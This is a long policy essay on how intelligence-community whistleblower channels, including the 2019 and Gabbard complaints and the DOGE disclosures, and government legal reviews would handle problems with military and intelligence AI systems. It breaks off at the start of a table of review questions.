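Under the usual procedure, the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, would have forwarded the complaint within a week. Instead, he asked the White House counsel's office whether the call was covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. The office replied that much of it was. ODNI also asked the OLC whether the complaint was an urgent concern.

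On 3 September the OLC answered that the complaint was not an "urgent concern". It reasoned that the statute covered intelligence activities under the Director's authority, but the president was not a member of the intelligence community and a conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity. It concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. The OLC referred the matter to the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which found no campaign finance violation.

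Atkinson disagreed and told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed. The law requires the IC IG to notify the intelligence committees of unresolved differences with the Director. Maguire forwarded the complaint on 25 September, after the White House released its record of the call, and the House impeached Trump that December.

In the intelligence act for 2022, Congress responded to the 2019 dispute by giving the inspectors general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The following year's act removed the requirement that the matter fall under the Director's authority, on which the OLC had partly based its argument. But an urgent concern must still involve an intelligence activity, so an IG could independently reach the same conclusion as the OLC. The statute also still bars judicial review, so an employee could not sue a Director who refused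 to forward a complaint. And because the IG's decision is final, an employee whose complaint the IG considers non-urgent has nobody to appeal to.

In April 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released documents about the 2019 complaint and accused Atkinson of weaponising the process. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Atkinson interviewed only four people, relied on second-hand accounts, never asked for the record of the call and ignored the OLC. ODNI also objects that the complainant was a registered Democrat who had not told investigators about an earlier contact with the committee's Democratic staff.

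Some of these criticisms are fair, since asking for the record of the call would have been an obvious step even if the White House had refused. But under the statute, an IG has to decide only whether a complaint *appears* credible, and the complainant does not need first-hand knowledge. Atkinson told the committee at the time that he had not investigated whether all the alleged events took place. An employee's politics may justify checking the evidence carefully, but they do not make an allegation false.

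Two days after the release, ODNI confirmed that it had sent the Justice Department at least one criminal referral concerning the complainant and Atkinson, according to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026). The Standing found no direct evidence of a crime in the published documents. Section 3234 may offer little protection against such a referral, because it covers personnel actions such as dismissal and demotion and does not list criminal referrals. The military's statute, by contrast, expressly prohibits retaliatory investigations.

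### The complaint about Director Gabbard

Gabbard was by then the subject of a complaint herself. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee, whose name is not public, made two allegations: that officials had limited who could see a highly classified report, and that an agency's lawyers had not told the Justice Department about a possible crime. The employee alleged political motives in both cases. News organisations citing anonymous sources reported that the NSA had intercepted a call in which two foreigners mentioned someone close to President Trump, and that the complaint accused Gabbard of stopping the NSA from telling other agencies about the call. AP could not immediately confirm these reports.

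The employee's lawyers give a chronology in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). The employee filed a one-page complaint in mid-April and added the classified evidence by 21 May. On 4 June Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. The employee learned this on 6 June, said that day that they would go to Congress, and asked for the Director's security guidance. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the allegation about the report did not appear credible, but still could not assess the one about the lawyers. The employee's side did not hear of this second decision until the following February.

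The employee still had the right to go to Congress, so the IC IG's office asked ODNI for the guidance at least once a month. Fox took over in October. When he raised the matter with Gabbard in December, she replied that she had been unaware of it and would provide the guidance as soon as practicable (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*). The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence on 2 February 2026. ODNI gave Fox guidance for transmitting it the same day, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard whistleblower hits her with ultimatum over secret complaint*. Fox then showed the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who had to return it and could not take notes.

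Gabbard's office said everything she did was lawful and called the accusations politically motivated, according to Nextgov's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Its general counsel, Jack Dever, pointed out that the law sets no deadline for security guidance and blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. Gabbard acknowledged that she had known of a complaint against her since June, but said in response to the press coverage that she had first seen it about two weeks earlier, according to MEAWW's *Gabbard responds to 'propaganda media' claims on whistleblower complaint delay*. She also said her former acting general counsel had never told her the guidance was still pending.

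Fox supported parts of this account. He called the underlying report the most sensitive the office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint. He also wrote that he would probably not have considered the complaint an urgent concern, but that he respected Johnson's decision. Fox is a former Gabbard aide, according to CBS News, which makes his judgement less persuasive to her critics.

Whistleblower Aid accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. It denied that the intake form contained any compartmented information and said the employee supplied the sensitive evidence later, at the request of the IC IG's investigators. It also pointed to Dennis Kirk, an adviser Gabbard placed inside the IC IG's office in May 2025, who reported to her. Her press secretary said Kirk was there for the transition and had found "politicization" in the office. No public evidence connects Kirk to the delay.

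The dispute continued after eight legislators saw the complaint, because the employee wanted to brief the full intelligence committees in person. On 24 February, the committees' senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, complained that the employee still had no guidance. They also wrote that the intelligence agencies, citing executive privilege, had refused to show the Gang of Eight an unredacted copy of the underlying report (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They called this unprecedented and asked whether the president had personally asserted the privilege. Republicans rejected the complaint (PBS, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*). Gabbard left office in June 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*), and there seems to be no public report that the employee ever received the guidance.

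The public evidence does not establish whether the delay was deliberate, but secrecy alone is a poor explanation for its length. According to Fox, the agency that produced the report already had long-standing rules for briefing such material to the Gang of Eight, and Gabbard says the complaint reached them within about two weeks of her first seeing it. Her staff may have neglected the request, or someone may have preferred to leave it unanswered, and the procedure allowed either.

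### The proposed seven-day deadline

The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would limit such delays. Under the published text, an employee would no longer have to wait for the Director's security direction if it did not arrive within seven days of the employee's notice. The deadline would apply to complaints through the IC IG or the CIA's inspector general. The bill would not amend the parallel statute for the other agencies' IGs, so an NSA employee who complained to the NSA's own IG might still have to wait.

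The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days. That rule would arguably be better because it would take the decision away from an official who might be the subject of the complaint. Under the bill's text, the employee could approach the committees after a week, but could still break the law by taking a classified document to the wrong room or showing it to someone without the right clearance, so many people would probably still wait for instructions.

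Another section would require an agency's general counsel to notify the intelligence committees of any criminal referral of a current or former intelligence employee. This requirement would not prevent a referral like the one in April 2026, but Congress would learn of it.

The Senate committee reported its bill on 5 August 2026. The House committee approved its own version in July, according to Federal News Network. There seems to be no public report that either chamber has passed a bill since then. Congress has until January to enact one, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

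### Whether the channel filters or delays

The procedure helps protect secrets, because intelligence complaints can reveal how the government obtained its information, and a committee that received them directly might not know who was cleared to read them. The initial review also spares officials from answering to Congress over rumours and employment grievances. The complaint about collecting intelligence on Americans made a serious allegation, but the IC IG's office found that no collection had taken place.

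Saving the committees' time is a weaker argument. Fifty-two complaints in five years is about one every five weeks, and committee staff could surely read that many. They could also judge an allegation themselves if the IG sent it with a note explaining its weaknesses. Past Directors apparently allowed something close to this even for complaints the IG considered non-urgent.

A lawyer who represented Thomas Drake, an early user of the 1998 procedure, goes further in Salon (2026), calling the whistleblower system an "abject failure". That is too sweeping, since the 2019 complaint reached Congress within about six weeks despite opposition from the White House and the Justice Department. But it got there because Atkinson, whom Trump later removed, was willing to confront the Director. In 2025 the IC IG's office sent monthly reminders instead, and there is no public sign that it formally notified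 the committees of a disagreement. The employee's lawyers copied the committees on a letter in November, but the Gang of Eight saw the complaint only after the press reported it.

Delay also undermines secrecy. DeVine notes that employees who distrust the official channel are more likely to stay silent or take classified information elsewhere. A firm deadline, with guidance from someone other than the subject of the complaint, would make the channel easier to trust without making any documents public.

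If the complaint is about AI, the model and its logs may no longer exist after an eight-month delay, whereas an intelligence report will still be on file.

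## What insiders can notice about an AI system, and which insiders the law covers

Signs that something is wrong with an AI system usually reach several people in different jobs, some of them outside the government. Secrecy can stop these people from sharing what they notice. For example, an analyst inside a classified compartment may not be allowed to tell the company that built a model what the model got wrong.

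### Four people who might notice

The analyst who watches the alerts is the most likely to know that a particular output was wrong, since she sees the footage and may hear from the soldiers what was in the van. But she will rarely learn about hostile vehicles the software missed. She also can't easily tell a bad tool from a good one on a busy road. If 2,000 harmless vehicles pass each day and the software flags 1% of them, she will see 20 false alarms a day from a tool that may be working as promised. She would notice if the number rose to 60, though she might not know that engineers had installed a new version that week.

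The engineer who runs the software would know about the new version. Engineers see logs, settings and test results, and they can break the results down by type of vehicle or person to find a fault that doesn't show up in the overall error rate. They know much less about consequences, because the log may show only that someone approved the alert, not whether the soldiers then waved the van through or shot the driver. Deeks argues in the Miller Center extract that AI shifts power over operations towards engineers, who build values into a system when they decide which outcomes to prioritise. So the engineer best placed to find a fault may have introduced it, or work beside the colleague who did.

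A data manager knows where the training data came from and under what conditions the agency holds it. Of the four insiders, the data manager is perhaps the most likely to spot an outright breach of the law, because the rules on collecting and keeping data are older and more detailed than those on models. Deeks gives the example of data an agency collected without a required warrant. She expects government lawyers to find such data hard to trace, especially if a contractor trained the model. A data manager could save them the search, but even one who knows that the data went into a model can't tell whether it affected any particular output. Deleting the data doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

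An employee of the vendor may know about weaknesses that the agency has never heard of. Suppose the company's tests showed that the model confuses delivery vans with military trucks at dusk. The employee may not know that an agency uses the model at dusk, and the agency's evening analyst has never seen the test results. Either of them could report something, but it would take information from both to explain why delivery vans keep getting stopped.

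### Whether AI makes leaks less effective

Some insiders who distrust the official channels go to the press. Deeks writes that AI makes leaks a weaker check, at least "at first blush". She might be right for several reasons. If a model does the work of fifty analysts, fewer people know about the programme and could object to it. Those who remain may not realise that the model is doing anything improper. And most journalists could understand a leaked memo ordering an illegal act, but not a leaked file of model weights.

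One strong counterexample is the April 2024 report in the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army relied on the system despite knowing that it was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they could not test the system, but the leak revealed a claimed error rate, which no published American audit has done.

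AI also creates evidence that is easy to copy and sometimes easy to understand. A two-page test report with error rates for different groups could have more effect than a thousand pages of legal memos. Some systems are also known to many people; Maven, for example, has 100,000 users. Deeks's point therefore seems stronger for individual decisions than for whole programmes. A reporter who obtained the log entry for the bakery's van still couldn't explain why the model flagged it, but could report that the system exists, what the agency uses it for and how often it fails.

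### An unintended bias that no rule forbids

Suppose an engineer at an intelligence agency runs a tool that reads intercepted messages and flags people for investigation. It has processed messages from 100,000 harmless people, of whom 10,000 speak a minority dialect. The engineer finds that it wrongly flagged 600 of the dialect speakers (6%) and 900 of the others (1%). Dialect speakers are a tenth of the group but account for 40% of the mistakes. Nobody intended this difference, which arose because the training data contained few examples of the dialect. No written rule requires the agency to check for such differences.

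The engineer would have difficulty calling this a violation of law. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a government practice does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another; it must also have a discriminatory purpose. Telling the managers would not necessarily change the answer, because the Court required in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that officials act at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The result could be different if the agency had written its own accuracy requirement for the tool, or if another law restricted what the agency could do to people based on a flag.

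The engineer's best argument is that a serious deficiency can be an urgent concern even if it breaks no rule. How serious the problem is depends largely on what happens after a message is flagged. An inspector general could reasonably see a routine fault if a linguist reads each flagged message and discards the errors within an hour, but it would be hard to call 600 mistakes minor if a flag puts someone on a watchlist for years. The engineer should also explain how the tool is part of an intelligence activity, since the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community rejected the recent employment complaint partly because it lacked that connection.

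Managers could reply that the engineer merely disagrees with their policy, and mathematics gives them some support. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if real targets are more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool cannot equalise three things at once: the share of harmless people it flags, the share of targets it misses, and the share of its flags that are correct. Someone has to choose among them, and reasonable people choose differently. But if the managers never measured the difference, they have no policy for the engineer to disagree with. The complaint looks much more like a disagreement about policy if they measured the difference, recorded their reasons and accepted it.

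So the engineer should probably report a serious deficiency, and describe the missing examples, the error rates and the consequences without alleging prejudice. Timing could matter too. The complaint about collecting intelligence on Americans was rejected partly because the alleged order may have been "deliberative discussion rather than operational tasking". An inspector general might similarly decide that a biased tool is not yet an urgent concern while engineers are still testing it, even though it would be easiest to fix then.

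Even if the inspector general disagrees, the law against retaliation also covers reports of mismanagement. In 2022, Congress made that ground a little easier to use by removing the word "gross" before "mismanagement" in the provisions on contractors and security clearances, as DeVine explains.

### Employees, contractors and vendor staff

Someone who knows what the engineer knows but works for a different employer may be unable to use the urgent concern procedure. In the IC IG's 2025 case about secret material in products for foreign militaries, the office never decided whether the allegation was an urgent concern, because the complainant's employer did not qualify. The office has not identified the employer or said whether it was the company accused.

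Many people who build AI for the government could be in that position. A company may train a general-purpose model and sell it to a second company, which builds a platform on it and sells that to an agency. The second company is plainly a contractor, but it is less clear whether the first company's staff count as contractors, particularly if they never work on the government's version.

A vendor's employee can still contact the IC IG, who may receive complaints "from any person" about activities under the Director's authority. But the same provision provides for confidentiality and forbids retaliation only for complaints from intelligence community employees. The office could therefore act on an outsider's tip about a faulty model but be unable to protect the person who sent it.

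Other laws fill part of this gap. Section 4701 of Title 10 protects employees of DOD contractors and subcontractors who report, among other things, gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager at their own company, and can eventually sue over retaliation. The section does not cover employees of intelligence agencies' contractors when they disclose information about those agencies' activities. Those employees have to rely on the intelligence statutes. An employee who knows that a model has a fault but doesn't know which part of the government uses it may not be able to tell which law applies.

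The rules on security clearances protect more people. An intelligence community directive from 2014 covers contractors, consultants, members of the armed forces and anyone else whom the agency's head recognises as acting for the agency. But President Obama's 2012 directive required agencies to provide training on whistleblower rights only for employees with access to classified information, not for contractors. Contractors are the people most likely to understand a commercial model, but they may know less than employees about how to report a problem with it.

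The 1998 act makes no provision for members of the armed forces, including soldiers who use AI to find targets. A separate statute lets them go to any member of Congress or any inspector general, which is a wider choice than intelligence employees have, but it includes no procedure for protecting the classified information they pass on.

### Daniel Berulis and the missing logs

No public case yet shows what happens to a technical complaint about classified AI. Two disclosures from unclassified agencies in 2025 come closest, although neither was about AI. Both concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump created that January to cut costs and modernise government software.

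Daniel Berulis was in the engineer's position, helping to run the cloud systems of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces labour law in the private sector. In a sworn declaration, published in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), he described network traffic, security settings, bills and searches for suspicious activity from March 2025. These indicated that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the board's case management system, which holds confidential information about unions and companies. He also reported more than 20 blocked attempts to log in from Russia, apparently with the correct password for a new account that he linked to DOGE.

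Some of Berulis's most important evidence was the lack of records. Logs for the relevant period were missing, a monitoring tool was off, and nobody had documented changes to the security settings. He said a manager had passed on instructions to keep no records of DOGE's accounts. He acknowledged that he could not prove which data had left, and said he had tried to disprove his own theory. In late March the board's head of information security decided to call in the government's cyber emergency team, but Berulis says instructions to drop the report arrived within two weeks.

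NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) found support for the whistleblower's account in internal documents, and 11 technical experts reviewed the account. The NLRB replied that no breach had occurred and that DOGE had not asked for or received access. The board's inspector general opened an investigation the following month, which was still open in July 2026, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

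*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that two DOGE staff assigned to the board never signed in between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The auditors left out March, the month that matters most, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's investigation. NLRB officials told them that DOGE first made contact on 15 April, the day after Berulis's disclosure. If that is true, Berulis must be wrong about who was in the building in March.

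The NLRB deleted the DOGE staff's accounts on individual systems before GAO could examine them, as WIRED emphasised, so GAO could not check how much access those accounts allowed. The deletion is less damaging than it sounds, at least for the period GAO covered, because the main network accounts survived and their logs showed no sign-ins.

A very small office is handling the investigation. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists seven positions, four of them for auditors, and objects to a proposed cut of $600,000 from a budget request of $2.3 million. In an August 2025 audit, the office recommended that the board review its privileged accounts every year and bring its logging up to federal requirements. The board had carried out neither recommendation by March 2026. So Berulis's description of weak records seems credible, though this support is indirect and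 isn't evidence that anyone stole data.

Berulis left the board two weeks after his disclosure. Elliott reports in *He Blew the Whistle on DOGE. Then His Brakes Were Cut* that someone had taped a threatening note to Berulis's door, with photographs of him that appeared to come from a drone, and that he later found his car's brake lines cut. Police have no suspect. Berulis is suing Elon Musk, who led the DOGE effort, for suggesting that the complaint was deliberately false. A social media commentator claimed that the inspector general had rejected Berulis's complaint, but the dates of the case the commentator cited do not fit, and the NLRB confirmed to Elliott that Berulis's case was continuing.

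An engineer on a classified system would be worse off than Berulis in two ways. NPR could ask outside experts to check Berulis's evidence, but doing so with classified evidence would be a crime. And the IC IG would have only 14 days to judge whether an urgent concern appeared credible, whereas the NLRB's inspector general had not finished after 14 months.

### Charles Borges and the copied database

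In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged that a former senior DOGE official had copied the names, birthdays and Social Security numbers of more than 300 million Americans to a private section of the agency's cloud. Other former DOGE staff could access the copy, and Borges considered its security inadequate, according to Michigan Public (2025). His evidence included internal emails and a risk assessment. If the copying happened as he described, it might itself have broken the rules on handling the data, so he did not need to show that anyone had stolen it.

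The agency answered that the data was in a secure environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no compromise. Borges resigned within days, saying the agency had made his position impossible. In January 2026 the government disclosed that DOGE staff at the agency had accessed and shared sensitive data, which seemed to confirm some of his main concerns, according to PBS News Hour's *Whistleblower responds after DOJ says DOGE mishandled data* (2026). Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden were still demanding answers in July (FedScoop, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*, 2026). In November the group American Oversight sued for the agency's records (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database*, 2026).

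Borges has had more public vindication than Berulis, perhaps partly because of their jobs. A data manager like Borges can often identify a dataset, where it is and who approved moving it. Berulis had to infer what happened from network traffic and gaps in the logs. In a dispute over AI, someone who can prove that a model's training data came from a forbidden source may likewise have an easier case than someone who has only noticed the model behaving oddly.

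### The Office of Special Counsel

Both men wrote to congressional committees and to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from most civilian federal employees and is unrelated to the special counsels who prosecute politically sensitive cases. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it can require the agency's head to investigate, and it sends the resulting report and its own assessment to the president and Congress. It also investigates retaliation and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, to reverse a dismissal.

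The office is of little use for classified intelligence work. The law excludes intelligence agency staff from the office's protection against retaliation. If someone gives the office a disclosure containing secret foreign intelligence, the office must pass it to the president's national security adviser and the congressional intelligence committees, and its role then ends. The office could be more useful to a civilian in an ordinary part of DOD who notices that a logistics or personnel model is failing.

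It has also lost much of its independence since 2025. That February, President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge reinstated him, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect in March, and he dropped the case. For much of 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked enough members to decide appeals.

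By August the acting Special Counsel was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative. Borges's lawyers addressed their letter, Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), to Greer, so a complaint about a team the president had created went to a member of the president's cabinet. Greer may have handled it fairly, but an employee deciding whether to come forward had good reason to hesitate.

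### Refusing to build it

Staff at technology companies can also put pressure on their employer directly. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave Project Maven, in which it was helping DOD analyse drone footage. Google's managers replied that the work was not for offensive purposes. About a dozen employees reportedly resigned. That June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

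The signatories objected to Google doing this work at all, not to a broken rule or a faulty model. Under the intelligence statutes, that would count as a difference of opinion about public policy. They succeeded because Google needed its engineers more than it needed the contract. But DOD carried on with other suppliers, and Maven grew into the system DOD uses today. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A protest like this can change who builds a system without changing how the government uses it. It also depends on staff knowing about the work, which a company can prevent by giving a classified project to a small, cleared team.

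In May 2025, a bipartisan group of legislators led by Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report certain AI problems to federal authorities, Congress or their own managers. Those problems include violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to court. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

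The bill would help someone who reports that a company has concealed a dangerous fault from the government, but as introduced it appears to contain no procedure for classified information. The vendor's employee who knows that the model confuses vans with trucks at dusk would also need grounds to believe that the error poses a specific danger. That employee may lack the clearance to learn that soldiers are stopping people because of it.

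## How government lawyers review an AI system

A lawyer who reviews a system before the agency buys or uses it may be able to prevent a problem that an employee could only report afterwards. Legal review of commercial AI now matters more because a January 2026 DOD policy seeks AI contracts that allow "any lawful use" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A company that agrees gives up its say over what DOD does with its model, and the main remaining limit is the law as DOD's lawyers interpret it.

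### Who advises whom

A commander who wants to know whether a strike is lawful asks a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who serves with the unit. A Judge Advocate General heads the legal corps in each of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. General counsels are civilians. The president appoints the general counsels of DOD, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them.

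The Justice Department's OLC and National Security Division are also involved. The division, created in 2006, is closer to daily operations than OLC. Its lawyers represent the government before the FISC, check how agencies carry out surveillance, and help the Attorney General review the agencies' rules on Americans' data.

When a question affects several agencies, their senior lawyers discuss it in the Lawyers Group, an interagency committee led by the legal adviser to the National Security Council. *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (Hathaway 2021) traces the group's history, partly through interviews with lawyers from four administrations. Hathaway, a Yale law professor who worked for DOD's general counsel in 2014 and 2015, argues that OLC was never the central actor in national security law. She also argues that it has lost influence, partly because its opinions often become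 public against the wishes of the president's staff. So OLC, the office outsiders know best, may never hear of a question about a secret AI system.

Secrecy can limit a legal review to a few lawyers. Charlie Savage later reported in the *New York Times* that four lawyers worked on the legality of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and that secrecy kept them from consulting their own staff. In the Miller Center extract, Deeks imagines the same lawyers also having to consider AI tools that had found and targeted bin Laden. They would have needed an engineer to explain the tools, so one more person would have had to know about the operation.

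### The legal review of a new weapon

DOD has required lawyers to review new weapons since 1974. The reviewer works from a description of the weapon, its intended use and its test results. The three main questions in DOD's *Law of War Manual* are whether a treaty or other rule bans this kind of weapon, whether it is calculated to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Because the review concerns the weapon's intended use, a rifle passes easily even though a soldier could murder someone with it. Commanders and their judge advocates consider each attack later, when they know the target and who is nearby.

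This division of work suits rifles better than machine-learning software. A vehicle detector may reliably tell tanks from trucks in open desert but fail in a town. The first lawyer therefore has to know where the system was tested. The judge advocate advising on a strike has to know whether current conditions resemble those in the tests, but may never have seen the test report.

DOD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both need a legal review and must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that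 this judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to control every shot.

Many autonomous weapons also need two approvals from senior officials. The military service that wants the weapon first determines whether it is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. If the weapon is not exempt, two under secretaries of defense (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. They must verify seven things, including that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that a realistic test plan exists and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

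Testing follows and should include attempts to deceive the system, as an enemy might. Before DOD fields the weapon, three officials check it against a second list of seven requirements, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then the tests and the full legal review must be complete, and the service must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. DOD's general counsel coordinates the legal reviews at both stages.

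In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals. The waiver does not cover the separate requirement for a legal review, so lawyers would still have to review the system, though probably in a hurry.

Outsiders do not know how often DOD has used this procedure. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Four years later, officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required DOD to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of waivers. The law that added the waiver notices also added legal reviews to the yearly report, according to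 AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. The exclusion of cyber tools is significant because, as Deeks warns in Just Security, American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate to armed conflict without anyone deciding to escalate. The last exclusion could cover software that recommends targets. If the software is part of a particular weapon, the directive treats "cuing potential targets to operators" as a semi-autonomous function. If it runs on an intelligence platform that serves many units, DOD's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the directive does not apply.

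### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave DOD until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. DOD does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. DOD must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why, so some members of Congress would know about an unannounced revision.

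Much of the argument about the update concerns software that recommends targets. Senator Ruben Gallego asked DOD in June how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by AI "targeting recommendations", and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis (Gallego (2026)). The analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, want DOD to treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's bill emphasises human judgement and responsibility but urges DOD to "maximize uses" of the technology, as Liang reports.

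*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. That has some merit, since engineers and lawyers have worked with the present categories for years. But a definition that depends on who selects the target is hard to apply when software ranks the candidates and an officer accepts the first one, even though the officer has, at least formally, selected it.

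### The approval of an intelligence tool

No equivalent procedure exists for intelligence software. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, regulates what agencies do and whose information they use. A lawyer reviewing a tool that reads intercepted messages and flags people therefore has to find a rule for each thing the tool does.

Lawyers first check the agency's authority. The agency needs a recognised purpose, such as foreign intelligence, and must have obtained the messages lawfully. If it obtained them under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it must also follow the limits in that act and the FISC's orders, which the executive order cannot loosen.

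The lawyer then checks whether the system involves information about "US persons", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents and some organisations. An agency may collect, keep or share such information only under procedures that its head has issued and the Attorney General has approved, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence. DOD's current procedures date from 2016 and the CIA's from 2017. DOD's require officials to consider how much of the information would concern US persons, how sensitive it is and how intrusive the collection would be. If these factors raise special concerns, a senior official must decide whether to go ahead with the collection and whether to add safeguards.

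The lawyer next checks the rules on retention. Under DOD's procedures, an agency generally has up to five years to decide whether it may permanently keep information it deliberately collected about an American. That rule is fairly easy to apply to a stored message, but it is less clear what should happen to a model trained on it. The lawyer must also check the rules on sharing before the tool sends an American's name to another agency.

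The Attorney General must approve each use of a technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, and must first find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The order also requires agencies operating inside the country or targeting Americans abroad to use the least intrusive techniques feasible.

If the existing procedures do not fit the tool, the agency has to change them and get the Attorney General's approval, which brings in the National Security Division. But if the agency's lawyers decide that the tool is only a faster way to analyse messages the agency already holds, they can clear it under the existing procedures without having to tell the Justice Department. That may be right for a better search engine, but it is more doubtful for a tool that draws conclusions about millions of people whose messages no analyst would have had time to read.

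### What the lawyers cannot easily see

Deeks identifies four things about an AI system that are hidden from a lawyer. The first is where the training data came from. Lawyers can insist on a list of sources as a condition of approval if they ask early, but they may have to rely on what people remember if they first see the model when it is finished.

It is also hard to know which factors the model weighs. Unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes, lawyers cannot assume that a score of 0.87 means 87 out of 100 people with that score are real targets.

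Many legal rules assume that a person will make a judgement, and Deeks notes that lawyers may struggle to decide whether a machine may make it instead. The standard of "probable cause to believe", for example, assumes that an official holds the belief. For weapons, the *Law of War Manual* places the duties to spare civilians on the people who use them, so a commander cannot transfer those duties to software. The manual does not settle how far the commander may rely on the software's advice.

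Legal review of an AI system can depend on how the rules define a word such as "collection". Under DOD's 1982 procedures, electronic data counted as collected only once somebody had processed it into intelligible form. The 2016 version counts information as collected when the agency receives it. Under the old wording, lawyers could have argued about whether a model that reads raw data had "collected" anything. Other laws are broader. Congress has authorised presidents to use "necessary and appropriate force", and Deeks doubts that engineers can easily turn a phrase like that into software that reflects what Congress meant.

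Her last concern is the values that engineers build in when they decide how examples should be labelled and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose they treat missing an attacker as ten times worse than flagging a harmless driver. The sensible policy is then to flag any vehicle with more than a one in eleven chance of being hostile, because at that point ten times the chance of an attacker equals the chance of a harmless driver. A lawyer would review a policy memo that said this, but might miss the same choice in software, where it may be one number in a settings file.

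### A tool that nominates targets

Suppose DOD wants to start using the software that flagged the bakery's van to nominate vehicles for air strikes. A targeting officer would check each nomination, and a commander would decide whether to strike. A lawyer reviewing the plan should ask at least the following questions.

| Question | Document that should answer it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
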